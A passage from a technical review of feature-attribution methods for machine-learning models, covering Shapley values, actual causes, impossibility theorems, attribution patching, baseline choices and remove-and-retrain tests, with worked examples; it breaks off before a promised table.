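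Their solution is to let $v(S)$ be 1 if $S$ is a sufficient reason and 0 if it isn't, then apply Shapley's formula. The scores become 1 and 0 in the last example, and 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 for the function of four features. For the sign of $ab$ they are 1/2 each. A feature gets zero if and only if it is irrelevant. However, Létoffé and colleagues prove that the new scores are NP-hard to compute, even for a class of circuits on which ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time. The new value function also discards all information about how far the output moves.

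*The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts this value function and repeats the claim that the old one was the only source of the flaws. But sufficient reasons don't require Shapley's formula. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) uses other indices, some from the theory of voting power, to turn minimal sufficient reasons into scores, and rules out the Shapley value on axiomatic grounds. So even when the sets are exact, how to divide the credit is still disputed.

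### Actual causes

A person whom a bank classes as high-risk may care less about what keeps the prediction in place than about what would change it. For this, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use a definition of actual causes by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It also allows features to influence one another, according to a causal model that the user supplies. A set of features is an actual cause of a prediction if it meets three conditions:

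1. The features have their stated values, and the model makes the prediction.
2. Changing the features changes the prediction, if necessary while some other features stay at their actual values. The remaining features respond as the causal model dictates.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

If $a$ and $b$ are independent, each on its own is an actual cause of the sign of $ab$, but only the two together are a sufficient reason for it.

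The worked example is an applicant with a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow and no guarantor. A network predicts a 0.66 risk of default, above the bank's threshold of 0.5. High expenses are one cause, because lowering them reduces the risk to 0.41. Negative cashflow is another, but only if the applicant's unsecured exposure is held fixed. Otherwise, removing the negative cashflow creates unsecured exposure, and the risk stays high.

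That is a strange thing for a bank to believe, and it comes from how the causal model handles exceptions. Negative cashflow without a guarantor normally means unsecured exposure, but this applicant has no unsecured exposure. The model therefore treats the applicant as someone for whom the rule is reversed, both before and after the change.

The search is hard because each feature can be part of the cause, stay at its actual value, or follow the causal model. That makes about $3^n$ combinations for $n$ features, or 23 trillion for 28 features. The algorithm computes bounds on the network's output for whole groups of combinations, discards a group if no member can change the prediction, and splits it if the bounds are inconclusive. Strobel and colleagues prove that it returns all the minimal causes. In their tests, it finished every run with up to 28 features within three minutes, but a third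 of the runs with 30 features timed out, as did all runs with 34. The algorithm works only for features with two values.

Strobel and colleagues also applied the algorithm to a network that selects households in the US food-assistance programme for a benefits check. Treating the features as independent raised the median number of reported causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious under the causal model. On artificial data, most of the causes found under the independence assumption did change the prediction but were larger than necessary. Strobel and colleagues built the causal model from the programme's regulations. If that model has an arrow missing or pointing the wrong way, the algorithm will still return a complete list of causes, but some may be wrong.

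## Do attribution scores predict how the model responds when a feature is changed?

Searching for actual causes means changing features and rerunning the network, often a great many times. Most of those runs would be unnecessary if attribution scores predicted the effect of each change, and many people read the scores that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an inference that the scores don't support. Liu and colleagues (2021) studied the eligibility rules of cancer trials and concluded that rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on survival.

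### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a user has a yes-or-no question about a model near one input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. The user sees only the attribution scores and may turn them into an answer by any rule. Bilodeau and colleagues grade the rule the way statisticians grade a medical test. Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the truth is yes, and specificity is the probability of answering no when the truth is no. Each is measured on the model for which the rule does worst. They prove that for any complete and linear attribution method, and any sufficiently rich class of models,

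$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Always answering yes, whatever the scores are, gives sensitivity 1 and specificity 0, and flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both. So no way of reading the scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

Linearity here means just that, if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function and its own background values. The theorem limits what anyone can learn from a method that is both complete and linear in this sense. The two properties are compatible, since integrated gradients and Shapley values have both.

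The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the baseline, or at least part of the background distribution, lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. This is easy to satisfy, since a black image is usually far from the photograph under study. The second is that the model class contains functions that behave in the required way near the input and are piecewise linear with few pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks can represent such functions.

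A single feature $t$, with baseline 0 and actual value 1, is enough to see how the proof works. Compare

$$f_1(t) = t \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_2(t) = 3t - 4\,\text{ReLU}(t - 0.5).$$

Both functions return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness $t$ gets a score of 1 in both. But $f_2$ rises to 1.5 at $t = 0.5$ and then falls, so raising $t$ from 1 to 1.2 lowers its output to 0.8, while the same change raises the output of $f_1$ to 1.2. The example extends to models with other features, because adding the same function of those features to both $f_1$ and $f_2$ keeps the scores of $t$ equal, by linearity.

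A user who sees the score 1 must answer yes with the same probability $h$ for both models. The correct answer is yes for $f_1$, so sensitivity is at most $h$. The correct answer is no for $f_2$, so specificity is at most $1 - h$, and the inequality follows. With a background distribution instead of a single baseline, the proof adjusts the slope away from the input until the mean output gives the desired score. Any local behaviour is therefore compatible with any score, including zero.

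### Small changes and average models

The gradient distinguishes $f_1$ from $f_2$, since their slopes at 1 are 1 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough, while complete and linear methods can fail however small the change is, because a distant baseline still affects their scores.

How small the change must be depends on the model, but the published statement of the result obscures this by choosing one size of change for a whole class of models. The functions 0 and $Mt^2$ both have slope 0 at $t = 0$, yet for any nonzero change in $t$, a large enough $M$ makes the output of $Mt^2$ respond strongly. So the guarantee can use one size of change for a whole class of models only if something limits their curvature.

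Bilodeau and colleagues also consider how often a score has the wrong sign across typical models, rather than in the worst case. They take $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and the mean of $x^n$ over the background between 1/2 and 1. The proof also needs the mean of $x$ to be 0. The sign of any complete and linear score then differs from the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of the models. For example, with $a = 1$, $n = 2$ and a mean square of 0.6, the slope is 1 but the score is −0.6. These functions are far too simple for the main theorem to apply.

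### Eight datasets

Real networks come from training, which might rule out functions like $f_2$. To find out whether the problem persists, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, about wines, credit applications, chess endings, proteins and abalone, and three were sets of small images. For each network they took 20 test examples and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, which gave the correct answers to two questions:

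- Recourse: does the mean output rise more when the feature goes up or when it goes down? The rule was to answer "up" if the score exceeded a threshold.
- Spurious features: does the output vary more with this feature than with 80% of others? The rule was to answer yes if the absolute score exceeded a threshold.

Bilodeau and colleagues tried 40 thresholds for each method. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but in many cases they failed. On the images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are simpler, so their slopes stay about the same over a longer distance.

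The recourse test is unfair to scores that use a baseline. For $f(x) = 2x$ with a background mean of 0, raising $x$ always raises the output, but the Shapley value at $x = -0.5$ is −1 because $x$ is below its mean. The rule would therefore give the wrong direction, "down". If a feature's values lie evenly around its mean, this rule is at chance even for a linear model. That probably explains why integrated gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean. No value lies below the minimum, so the score has the same sign as the average slope. A user who knows the baseline could also divide the score by the feature's distance from it. The theorem doesn't have this weakness because it covers every rule, but the experiment is weak evidence of how well a careful reader of Shapley values could do.

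### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues advise people to decide exactly what they want to know and then test the model directly. Suppose the question is whether a network responds to a watermark that covers $p$ pixels. One can set those pixels at random to $n$ combinations of values within a distance $\delta$ of the actual ones, and see whether the output ever rises. If it never does so in truth, the test never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is 1. If it rises by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere, and can't change faster than $L$ per unit, the sensitivity is

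$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}.$$

If the output rises by $\varepsilon$ at one point, it stays above its old level everywhere within $\varepsilon / L$ of that point. These points form a small cube, and the fraction comes from the chance that a random combination lands in it.

In their example, $L = 1$, $\delta = 5\%$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, so the fraction is 0.4. For one pixel, five runs give a sensitivity above 90%. They estimate that ten pixels need roughly 20,000 runs (the formula gives about 22,000), and twenty would need about 200 million. They prove that such exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

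The formula can underestimate the number of runs needed, because it assumes that the whole cube lies inside the tested range. If the network responds only when all ten pixels are near their upper limits, only $1/2^{10}$ of the cube lies inside that range, and the test needs about 22 million runs. The formula also requires a value for $L$, which users of a large network rarely know. But for one or two features, direct testing takes few runs and needs no theory of attribution.

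### How much the theorem rules out

A guarantee about the worst model in a class may matter little to someone who has an ordinary one. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if adding it to the model's prediction on one input rules out more of the predictions the model might make on other inputs. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if the function's slope and curvature are limited. Shapley values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but become informative if the tree's depth is limited.

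A simpler model helps only if the user knows that it is simple. The depth of a decision tree is easy to look up, but a useful bound on the curvature of a large network is hard to find. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a bound on slope alone doesn't avoid the impossibility theorem. Günther and colleagues suggest giving people information about the model's stability along with the explanation. They think the lack of a guarantee is a smaller problem for a developer who is debugging than for someone who has to rely on the explanation of a loan decision, presumably because the developer can check a suspicion by running the model.

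The theorem of Bilodeau et al. requires a rich class of models, but its proof uses functions as simple as $f_2$, with no interactions between features. You et al. misdescribe the proof when they say the theorem assumes complex functions with many linear pieces. On that basis, they consider their own lower bound for sums of contributions more worrying, since it applies to simple polynomials.

Another reply is that some users don't want a forecast. A customer whose premium is 300 dollars above the baseline may want to know how the 300 dollars divide among the entries on the form. For that purpose a score of 1 is right for both $f_1$ and $f_2$, since each output is 1 above its baseline. This is a fair defence of complete methods, but it doesn't cover the uses for which people most often recommend them. For example, the customer can't tell from this division which entry to change.

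### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues make forecasting part of their definition of faithfulness. In their 2026 definition, an attribution is faithful only relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, and it must meet two conditions. Agreement requires

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit of token $y$ after an intervention, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the change that the scores imply, worked out without running the altered model. Validity requires that training prepared the model for such interventions. Masking a word is valid for a model that met masked words throughout training, for instance.

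The product $ab$ at $(0.5, 0.5)$ shows why the family of interventions has to be part of the definition.

| Change | Actual effect on the output | Implied by the gradient | Implied by integrated gradients or Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise $a$ by 0.1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | – |
| Set $a$ to 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Set $a$ and $b$ to 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, the gradient is faithful for changes to one feature, and the two complete methods are faithful for resetting both features. No pair of scores is faithful for all the removals, because each score would have to be 0.25 and so would their sum.

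Madsen and colleagues argue that gradients fall short on agreement, and that perturbation methods such as SHAP fall short on validity when their replacement values are unlike anything in the training data. A model that adds up concept contributions achieves agreement with $\xi = 0$ for changes to those contributions, and training on masked text makes removing words valid. But scores for words can still fail agreement. If two words affect a logit only in combination, as $a$ and $b$ do, the problem in the table arises no matter how often the model saw masks in training.

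### Replacing an internal activation

Researchers who study the insides of language models ask the same question about components such as attention heads. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts that differ in, say, one name. They rerun it on one prompt, with one component's activation replaced by its value from the other, and measure how much the output changes. That output is often the difference between the logits of two possible answers. The result is exact, but each component needs its own run, and a model can have hundreds of thousands of components.

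Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single gradient computation. Let $M(a)$ be the output as a function of the activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the change that the patch makes. The true effect and its estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta.$$

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^T H \delta$ plus a remainder, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $a$. For $M(a) = a^2$, changing $a$ from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1. The gradient predicts a fall of 2, and the curvature term of 1 accounts for the difference.

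The estimate therefore fails when the network's response is strongly nonlinear between the old activation and the new one. Saturated attention is a common cause, because a patch may move a head's weight to another token entirely even though the gradient is almost zero. The head then looks unimportant when it isn't. To avoid this, *AtP* (2024) recomputes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for what comes after it.

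An early comparison in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimated and measured effects were only weakly related ($R^2 = 0.27$). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which the paper takes to mean that the estimates are about twice too large. But an $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, which would give a slope of 0.52 if the two sets of numbers had the same spread. The estimates were therefore often wrong in both directions rather than too large overall.

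Zhang and Wang measured the error for 14 pairs of models and tasks. For the five components with the largest true effects, the mean error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, the estimate for one attention head was 4.4 times too small, which moved the head from 7th place to 27th. They then added the curvature term, either once or in five small steps from $a$ to $a + \delta$. The table gives the percentage error for some of the pairs. In the task with names, the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to.

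| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature term added once | In five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

The first two rows support the view that curvature in the rest of the network causes most of the error. The last two are puzzling because both errors should vanish with enough steps. A patch moves one component along a straight line, so the gradient integrated along that line is exactly the true effect, and the stepwise correction has the same limit. Instead, the two approximations have errors within 0.1 points of each other and far from zero. More steps might still help, but both seem to have nearly converged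 to something other than the measured effect. Perhaps the estimates and the measurements don't refer to quite the same intervention. If so, curvature isn't the main source of error on the factual tasks.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but nearly two thirds of its warnings were false alarms.

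*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) presents a method that learns the errors of attribution patching from data. In a small example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Many components' errors had the same sign on a single prompt, and a component's error tended to recur from one prompt to the next. The method measures a sample of components exactly, shifts all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and uses the remaining computing time to check the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. For average effects over many prompts on a factual task, corrections learned from earlier prompts lowered the error by 75% to 79%.

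All these figures are for one component at a time. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate estimates for single components don't show what happens when several change together. The gradient of $ab$ has the same limitation.

### Shapley values for sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of many learned features, only a few of them active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) tested whether Shapley values identify the features that matter. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell positive from negative film reviews using such features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, and computed Shapley values for the probe. They then raised each of 116 features in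 the language model and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

| Score | Rank correlation with the size of the effect | With its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Shapley values, small neural network as probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, small neural network as probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |

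Only correlations of 0.26 and above were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Shapley values were weakly related to the size of the effects and unrelated to their direction, while the probe's plain weights predicted direction fairly well.

At least for the linear probe, averaging explains why the scores did not predict the direction of the model's response. A feature's Shapley value in one sentence is its weight times the difference between its value and the background mean. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these Shapley values over 2,000 sentences, which gives the weight times the difference between the feature's mean in those sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from random splits of the same reviews, so this difference is mostly noise and its sign is close to random. The average would not have predicted direction even if the language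 model had followed the probe's weights exactly.

Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem and did somewhat better. Among active features, their correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. These correlations are still weak, possibly because the scores explain the probe, while the effects are changes in the language model's response. A probe can use information that the language model ignores when choosing the next word. Agreement between methods also did not mean that their scores predicted the effects well. For the neural-network probe, Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient × input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80.

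Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause that expressed an opinion, Shapley values identified the features that had changed much better than chance (0.79, where 0.5 is chance). When they deleted the one word that carried the sentiment, Shapley values did little better than chance (0.52). They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task.

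### Following influence through a written answer

When a language model reasons in several steps, a sentence of the prompt may affect the final answer only through text that the model wrote in between. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that the usual methods count only the prompt's direct influence on the answer. Their method, CAGE, first uses any attribution method to score the influence of every earlier sentence on each generated one. It drops negative scores and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Then it multiplies the scores along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the products.

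Suppose prompt sentences A and B contribute 0.8 and 0.2 to the model's first generated sentence, and that generated sentence and B each contribute 0.5 to the answer. A has no direct influence on the answer, but it contributes $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ through the generated sentence. B contributes 0.5 directly and $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ through the generated sentence, for a total of 0.6.

To test the scores, Walker and Ewetz replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens one by one, from the highest score down, and recorded the probability that the model would produce its original output. RISE, one of their two measures, is the area under this probability curve, so a faster fall gives a lower, better score. On three datasets and with five underlying attribution methods, CAGE beat the direct scores in all 80 comparisons in the main results, by an average of 11% on two of the datasets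 and 16% on the third, a set of maths problems. Some gains were tiny. For example, with integrated gradients on Qwen 3 8B, RISE improved from 0.210 to 0.202 on a task of repeating facts from the prompt.

Such consistency is good evidence that indirect influence matters. But the deletion test depends mainly on how an explanation ranks the sentences, so an explanation can do well even if its scores are far from the actual drop in probability after each deletion. It would then fail the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues. CAGE also can't predict that deleting a sentence would make the answer more likely, because it discards negative scores. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping them made the results worse, since positive and negative influences cancelled or grew unstable along the paths.

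## What should stand in for a missing or altered feature?

To delete a sentence from a prompt, Walker and Ewetz replaced it with end-of-sequence tokens. A prompt full of these tokens looks nothing like ordinary text, so part of the drop in probability may come from the unusual input rather than the missing sentence. Any method that removes features faces this problem, because a model with $n$ inputs needs $n$ numbers to run.

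The plain gradient needs no stand-in because it compares the input only with its immediate neighbourhood. Integrated gradients need a baseline, Shapley values need a rule for filling in absent features, and average causal effects need a range of settings to average over. Even the terms of an additive model depend on a choice of reference point, since adding 1 to one term and subtracting 1 from the offset changes that feature's contribution but leaves every output the same.

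### Black, average, blurred and sampled baselines

Sarpong and Commey list the usual baselines: all zeros, the average input, inputs drawn from the training data, and structured ones such as a blurred copy of the image. An example with two neighbouring pixels shows how much the choice matters. Suppose their brightnesses are $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$, and the output is the product, 0.4. With baseline $(a', b')$, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the first pixel a score of $(a - a')(b + b')/2$ and the second a score of $(b - b')(a + a')/2$.

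| Baseline | First pixel | Second pixel | Output minus baseline output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average picture (0.5, 0.5) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Blurred copy (0.65, 0.65) | 0.09 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Two sampled pictures, (0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.7), with the scores averaged | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| White (1, 1) | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.60 |

All five rows satisfy completeness, yet the second pixel's score ranges from −0.45 to 0.20. The two sampled pictures average to (0.5, 0.5), but their scores differ from those for the average picture because the model isn't linear. With any baseline, a pixel gets no credit if it already has its baseline value, so a black baseline gives none to the fur of a black cat. Blurring barely changes a large area of even colour, so a blurred baseline mostly gives credit to fine detail.

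### Adding a constant to every input

Zero has a further drawback as a baseline, since it depends on where a scale starts. The two equivalent networks in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* were a test for this. Kindermans and colleagues add a constant $m$ to every input and change the first layer's biases to cancel it:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (c - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + c.$$

Every picture still produces the same output, so they argue that its attributions should stay the same too.

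For $ab$ at $(0.5, 0.5)$ with $m = 1$ for both features, the test uses the model $(a - 1)(b - 1)$ and the input $(1.5, 1.5)$. The output is still 0.25 and both derivatives are still 0.5. Gradient × input rises from 0.25 to 0.75 for each feature. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline fall from 0.125 to −0.375, because $(0, 0)$ now corresponds to $(-1, -1)$ in the original model. If the baseline moves to $(1, 1)$ along with the data, the score is 0.125 again. So integrated gradients fail the test when the baseline is a fixed number, but pass when it is defined by what it represents, such as a black picture, and encoded the same way as the data.

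Average causal effects pass the test, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues state, because the average outputs and the range of settings both move with the data. Integrated gradients from the average input and Shapley values with a background sample also pass, so passing isn't unique to the causal approach. Chattopadhyay and colleagues are wrong to infer that a method fails the test only if other features' values bias a feature's score, because gradient × input fails even on the function $2x$, which has only one feature.

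The baseline proposed for average causal effects, described as "unbiased", is the model's average output over evenly spaced values of the feature. Adding a constant to the feature or changing its units doesn't affect this baseline, but moving to a curved scale does. Suppose a model outputs a person's income, which ranges from 1 to 100. Evenly spaced incomes give an average output of 50.5, so an income of 30 scores −20.5. If the model instead takes the logarithm of income as input and still outputs income, evenly spaced logarithms give an average output of 21.5, and the same income scores +8.5. Averaging over recorded incomes would give the same baseline on both scales.

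### A feature and its copy

Filling in a missing feature from recorded data raises another question, which is whether the filled-in value has to fit the features that remain. If $S$ is the set of known features, the two usual rules are

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The marginal rule draws the missing features $X_{\bar S}$ from the background distribution, regardless of the known features' values. The conditional rule draws them only from cases that match those values. The two rules are equivalent when the features are independent.

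Take again the model $f(a, b) = a$, where $b$ is always a copy of $a$ and both are equally often 0 and 1. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1 and the mean output is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide. Knowing $a$ settles the output under both rules, so the Shapley value of $b$ reduces to

$$\phi_b = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{b\}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big].$$

Under the conditional rule, $b = 1$ implies $a = 1$, so $v(\{b\}) = 1$, and $a$ and $b$ get 1/4 each. Under the marginal rule, $a$ still varies, so $v(\{b\}) = 1/2$. Then $b$ gets nothing and $a$ gets the whole 1/2.

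Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule on causal grounds. Setting $b$ to a different value doesn't change this model's output, so the conditional rule credits $b$ with an effect that belongs to $a$. The dummy axiom doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the values $v(S)$, which depend on $b$ under the conditional rule even though $f$ doesn't.

The designers of SHAP defined missing features by the conditional rule and used the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal rule should be the definition, and that estimating the conditional average more accurately therefore makes SHAP worse.

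They also ran experiments on linear models, using simulated data and motion recordings from smartphones. They took $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the true attribution, and the marginal scores came closer to it. But this formula is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the marginal scores could differ from it only through estimation error. The experiments therefore add little to the causal argument.

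### Running the model on impossible inputs

The main objection to the marginal rule is that it runs the model on inputs that can't occur, such as $a = 0$ with $b = 1$. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, illustrate this with handwritten digits, where the rule splices some pixels of one digit into others. The model wasn't trained on such pictures, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels a dog. If black pixels replace the missing ones, this tendency affects the scores for a real photograph of a dog.

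Marginal scores can also differ between models that give the same outputs on real data. If $a$ and $b$ are always equal in the data, the functions $f = a$ and $g = b$ agree on every input that occurs, but marginal scores give all the credit to $a$ for $f$ and to $b$ for $g$. Frye and colleagues produced a realistic case by taking a network that predicts from census records whether a person earns over 50,000 dollars and fine-tuning it to stop depending on the entry for sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the people, but the marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional scores were similar for both networks.

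Frye and colleagues see this as a way to hide bias. Yet the marginal score correctly shows that changing the entry for sex would not change the prediction. An auditor who wants to know whether the predictions still vary with a person's sex can use the conditional score or, more simply, compare the predictions for men and women.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a detector to find outliers among cases with 20 features. In an ordinary case, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In an outlier, the first five had the opposite value from the rest. The detector classified every case correctly, but the marginal scores failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of the explanations at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The conditional scores failed far less often. An unhelpful comparison seems to explain the marginal failures better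 than the detector's uncontrolled behaviour on unrealistic inputs, which Frye and colleagues blame. A splice of an all-0 case and an all-1 case really is an outlier, so the detector was right to flag it.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two rules a "catch-22". Their example against the marginal rule is a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. When the first two are held at 2 and 3, the rule will fill in third values other than 6, producing inputs that never occurred in training. They also object that redundant features change the scores under the conditional rule. If the data in the copy example gain a third copy, $c$, which the model also ignores, the scores of $a$ and $b$ drop from 1/4 to 1/6. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore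 report different scores for a sensitive feature, depending on whether they count its copy as a feature. The conditional rule also requires a distribution for each of the $2^n$ sets of known features, and errors in modelling these distributions affect the explanation.

Kumar and colleagues advise against using Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. The copy example suggests one such setting for each rule. The marginal score describes how changing a model's input affects its output, and the conditional score describes what can be inferred about the output from a feature's value.

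### Attempts at a compromise

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a method that requires more causal knowledge, namely how the features influence each other in the world. If $a$ causes $b$, setting $b$ doesn't change $a$, and $b$ gets no credit. If $b$ causes $a$, setting $b$ to 1 also makes $a$ equal to 1, and $b$ gets half the credit. The model is the same in both cases, so the scores partly describe causal relations in the world.

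*Threading the Needle* proposes multiplying the output by the probability density of the input, which gives little weight to improbable splices. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, showed that this can give a score of zero to the only feature the model uses. Suppose two features are independent with standard normal distributions, and $f(x) = e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density is proportional to $e^{-x_1^2/2}e^{-x_2^2/2}$, so the product depends only on $x_2$, and $x_1$ gets a score of zero.

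Blöbaum and Minorics had made the causal case for the marginal rule together with Janzing. With Taufiq they keep the intervention but discard results outside a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of plausible inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in \mathcal{Z}].$$

A classifier trained to recognise realistic inputs can define the region. The scores then no longer depend on how the model behaves outside it, and Taufiq and colleagues report that they are much less sensitive to correlations than conditional scores. In the copy example, however, this method still credits the unused feature $b$. After $b$ is set to 1, only $(1, 1)$ is plausible, so $v(\{b\}) = 1$ and $b$ gets half the credit, as under the conditional rule. If copying occasionally failed and $\mathcal{Z}$ included the mismatched cases, $b$ would get nothing. The choice of boundary for the plausible region can therefore determine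 whether an unused feature gets credit.

### Deleting features and retraining

Tests of attribution methods often delete the highest-scoring features and measure the loss of accuracy, so they need replacement values too. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the pictures looking unfamiliar to the network, rather than from lost information.

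One remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, ROAR deletes the top-scoring pixels from every training and test picture, trains five new networks, and compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from deleting random pixels. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random deletion. Averaging the gradients of noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, gave worse results, while averaging the squared gradients did far better than random deletion.

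ROAR fixes the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a new network instead of the one that the scores explain. In the copy example, deleting $a$ removes the only feature the original model used. A retrained model uses $b$ instead and loses no accuracy, so $a$ looks unimportant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy problem and suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the copies are gone. Such a drop would show that the copies matter together, but not which of them the original model used.

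Retraining thus measures what the data contain, much as the conditional rule does. Frye and colleagues found the same connection in a survey of drug use, where ten yes-or-no answers predict whether a person has taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers and computed Shapley values from the models' accuracies. The results matched the conditional scores of a single model trained on all ten.

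If the scores explain the correct class, the positions of the missing pixels may also reveal that class to the retrained network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is biased towards blurry attribution maps. A likely reason is that a network can guess a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large hole. Blurriness can't fully explain the original results, though, since ordinary SmoothGrad did badly.

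### Training the model on masked inputs

One can train the model itself to handle missing features instead of training a new model for every test. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to fill in masked words. Pretraining masks only about 15% of the words, and fine-tuning on a new task may undo what the model learned about masks. During fine-tuning they therefore left half of each batch intact, and in the other half they masked a random share of each text, from none to all of it.

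Fine-tuning with masked words didn't reduce accuracy on complete texts across 16 classification datasets. When every word was masked, an ordinarily fine-tuned model did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the models trained with masking did at least about as well as that. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also used a statistical test to compare the models' internal activations on masked texts with those on a reference set. The activations were consistently similar only in the models trained with masking. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that inputs are familiar. It also flagged completely masked texts as unfamiliar in a few datasets, possibly because the reference set contained few of them.

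They could then test attribution scores on the model people would actually use. They masked the highest-scoring words, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until every word was masked. The table shows the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, in percent. A higher value is better. Unsigned scores don't separate words that support a prediction from words that count against it.

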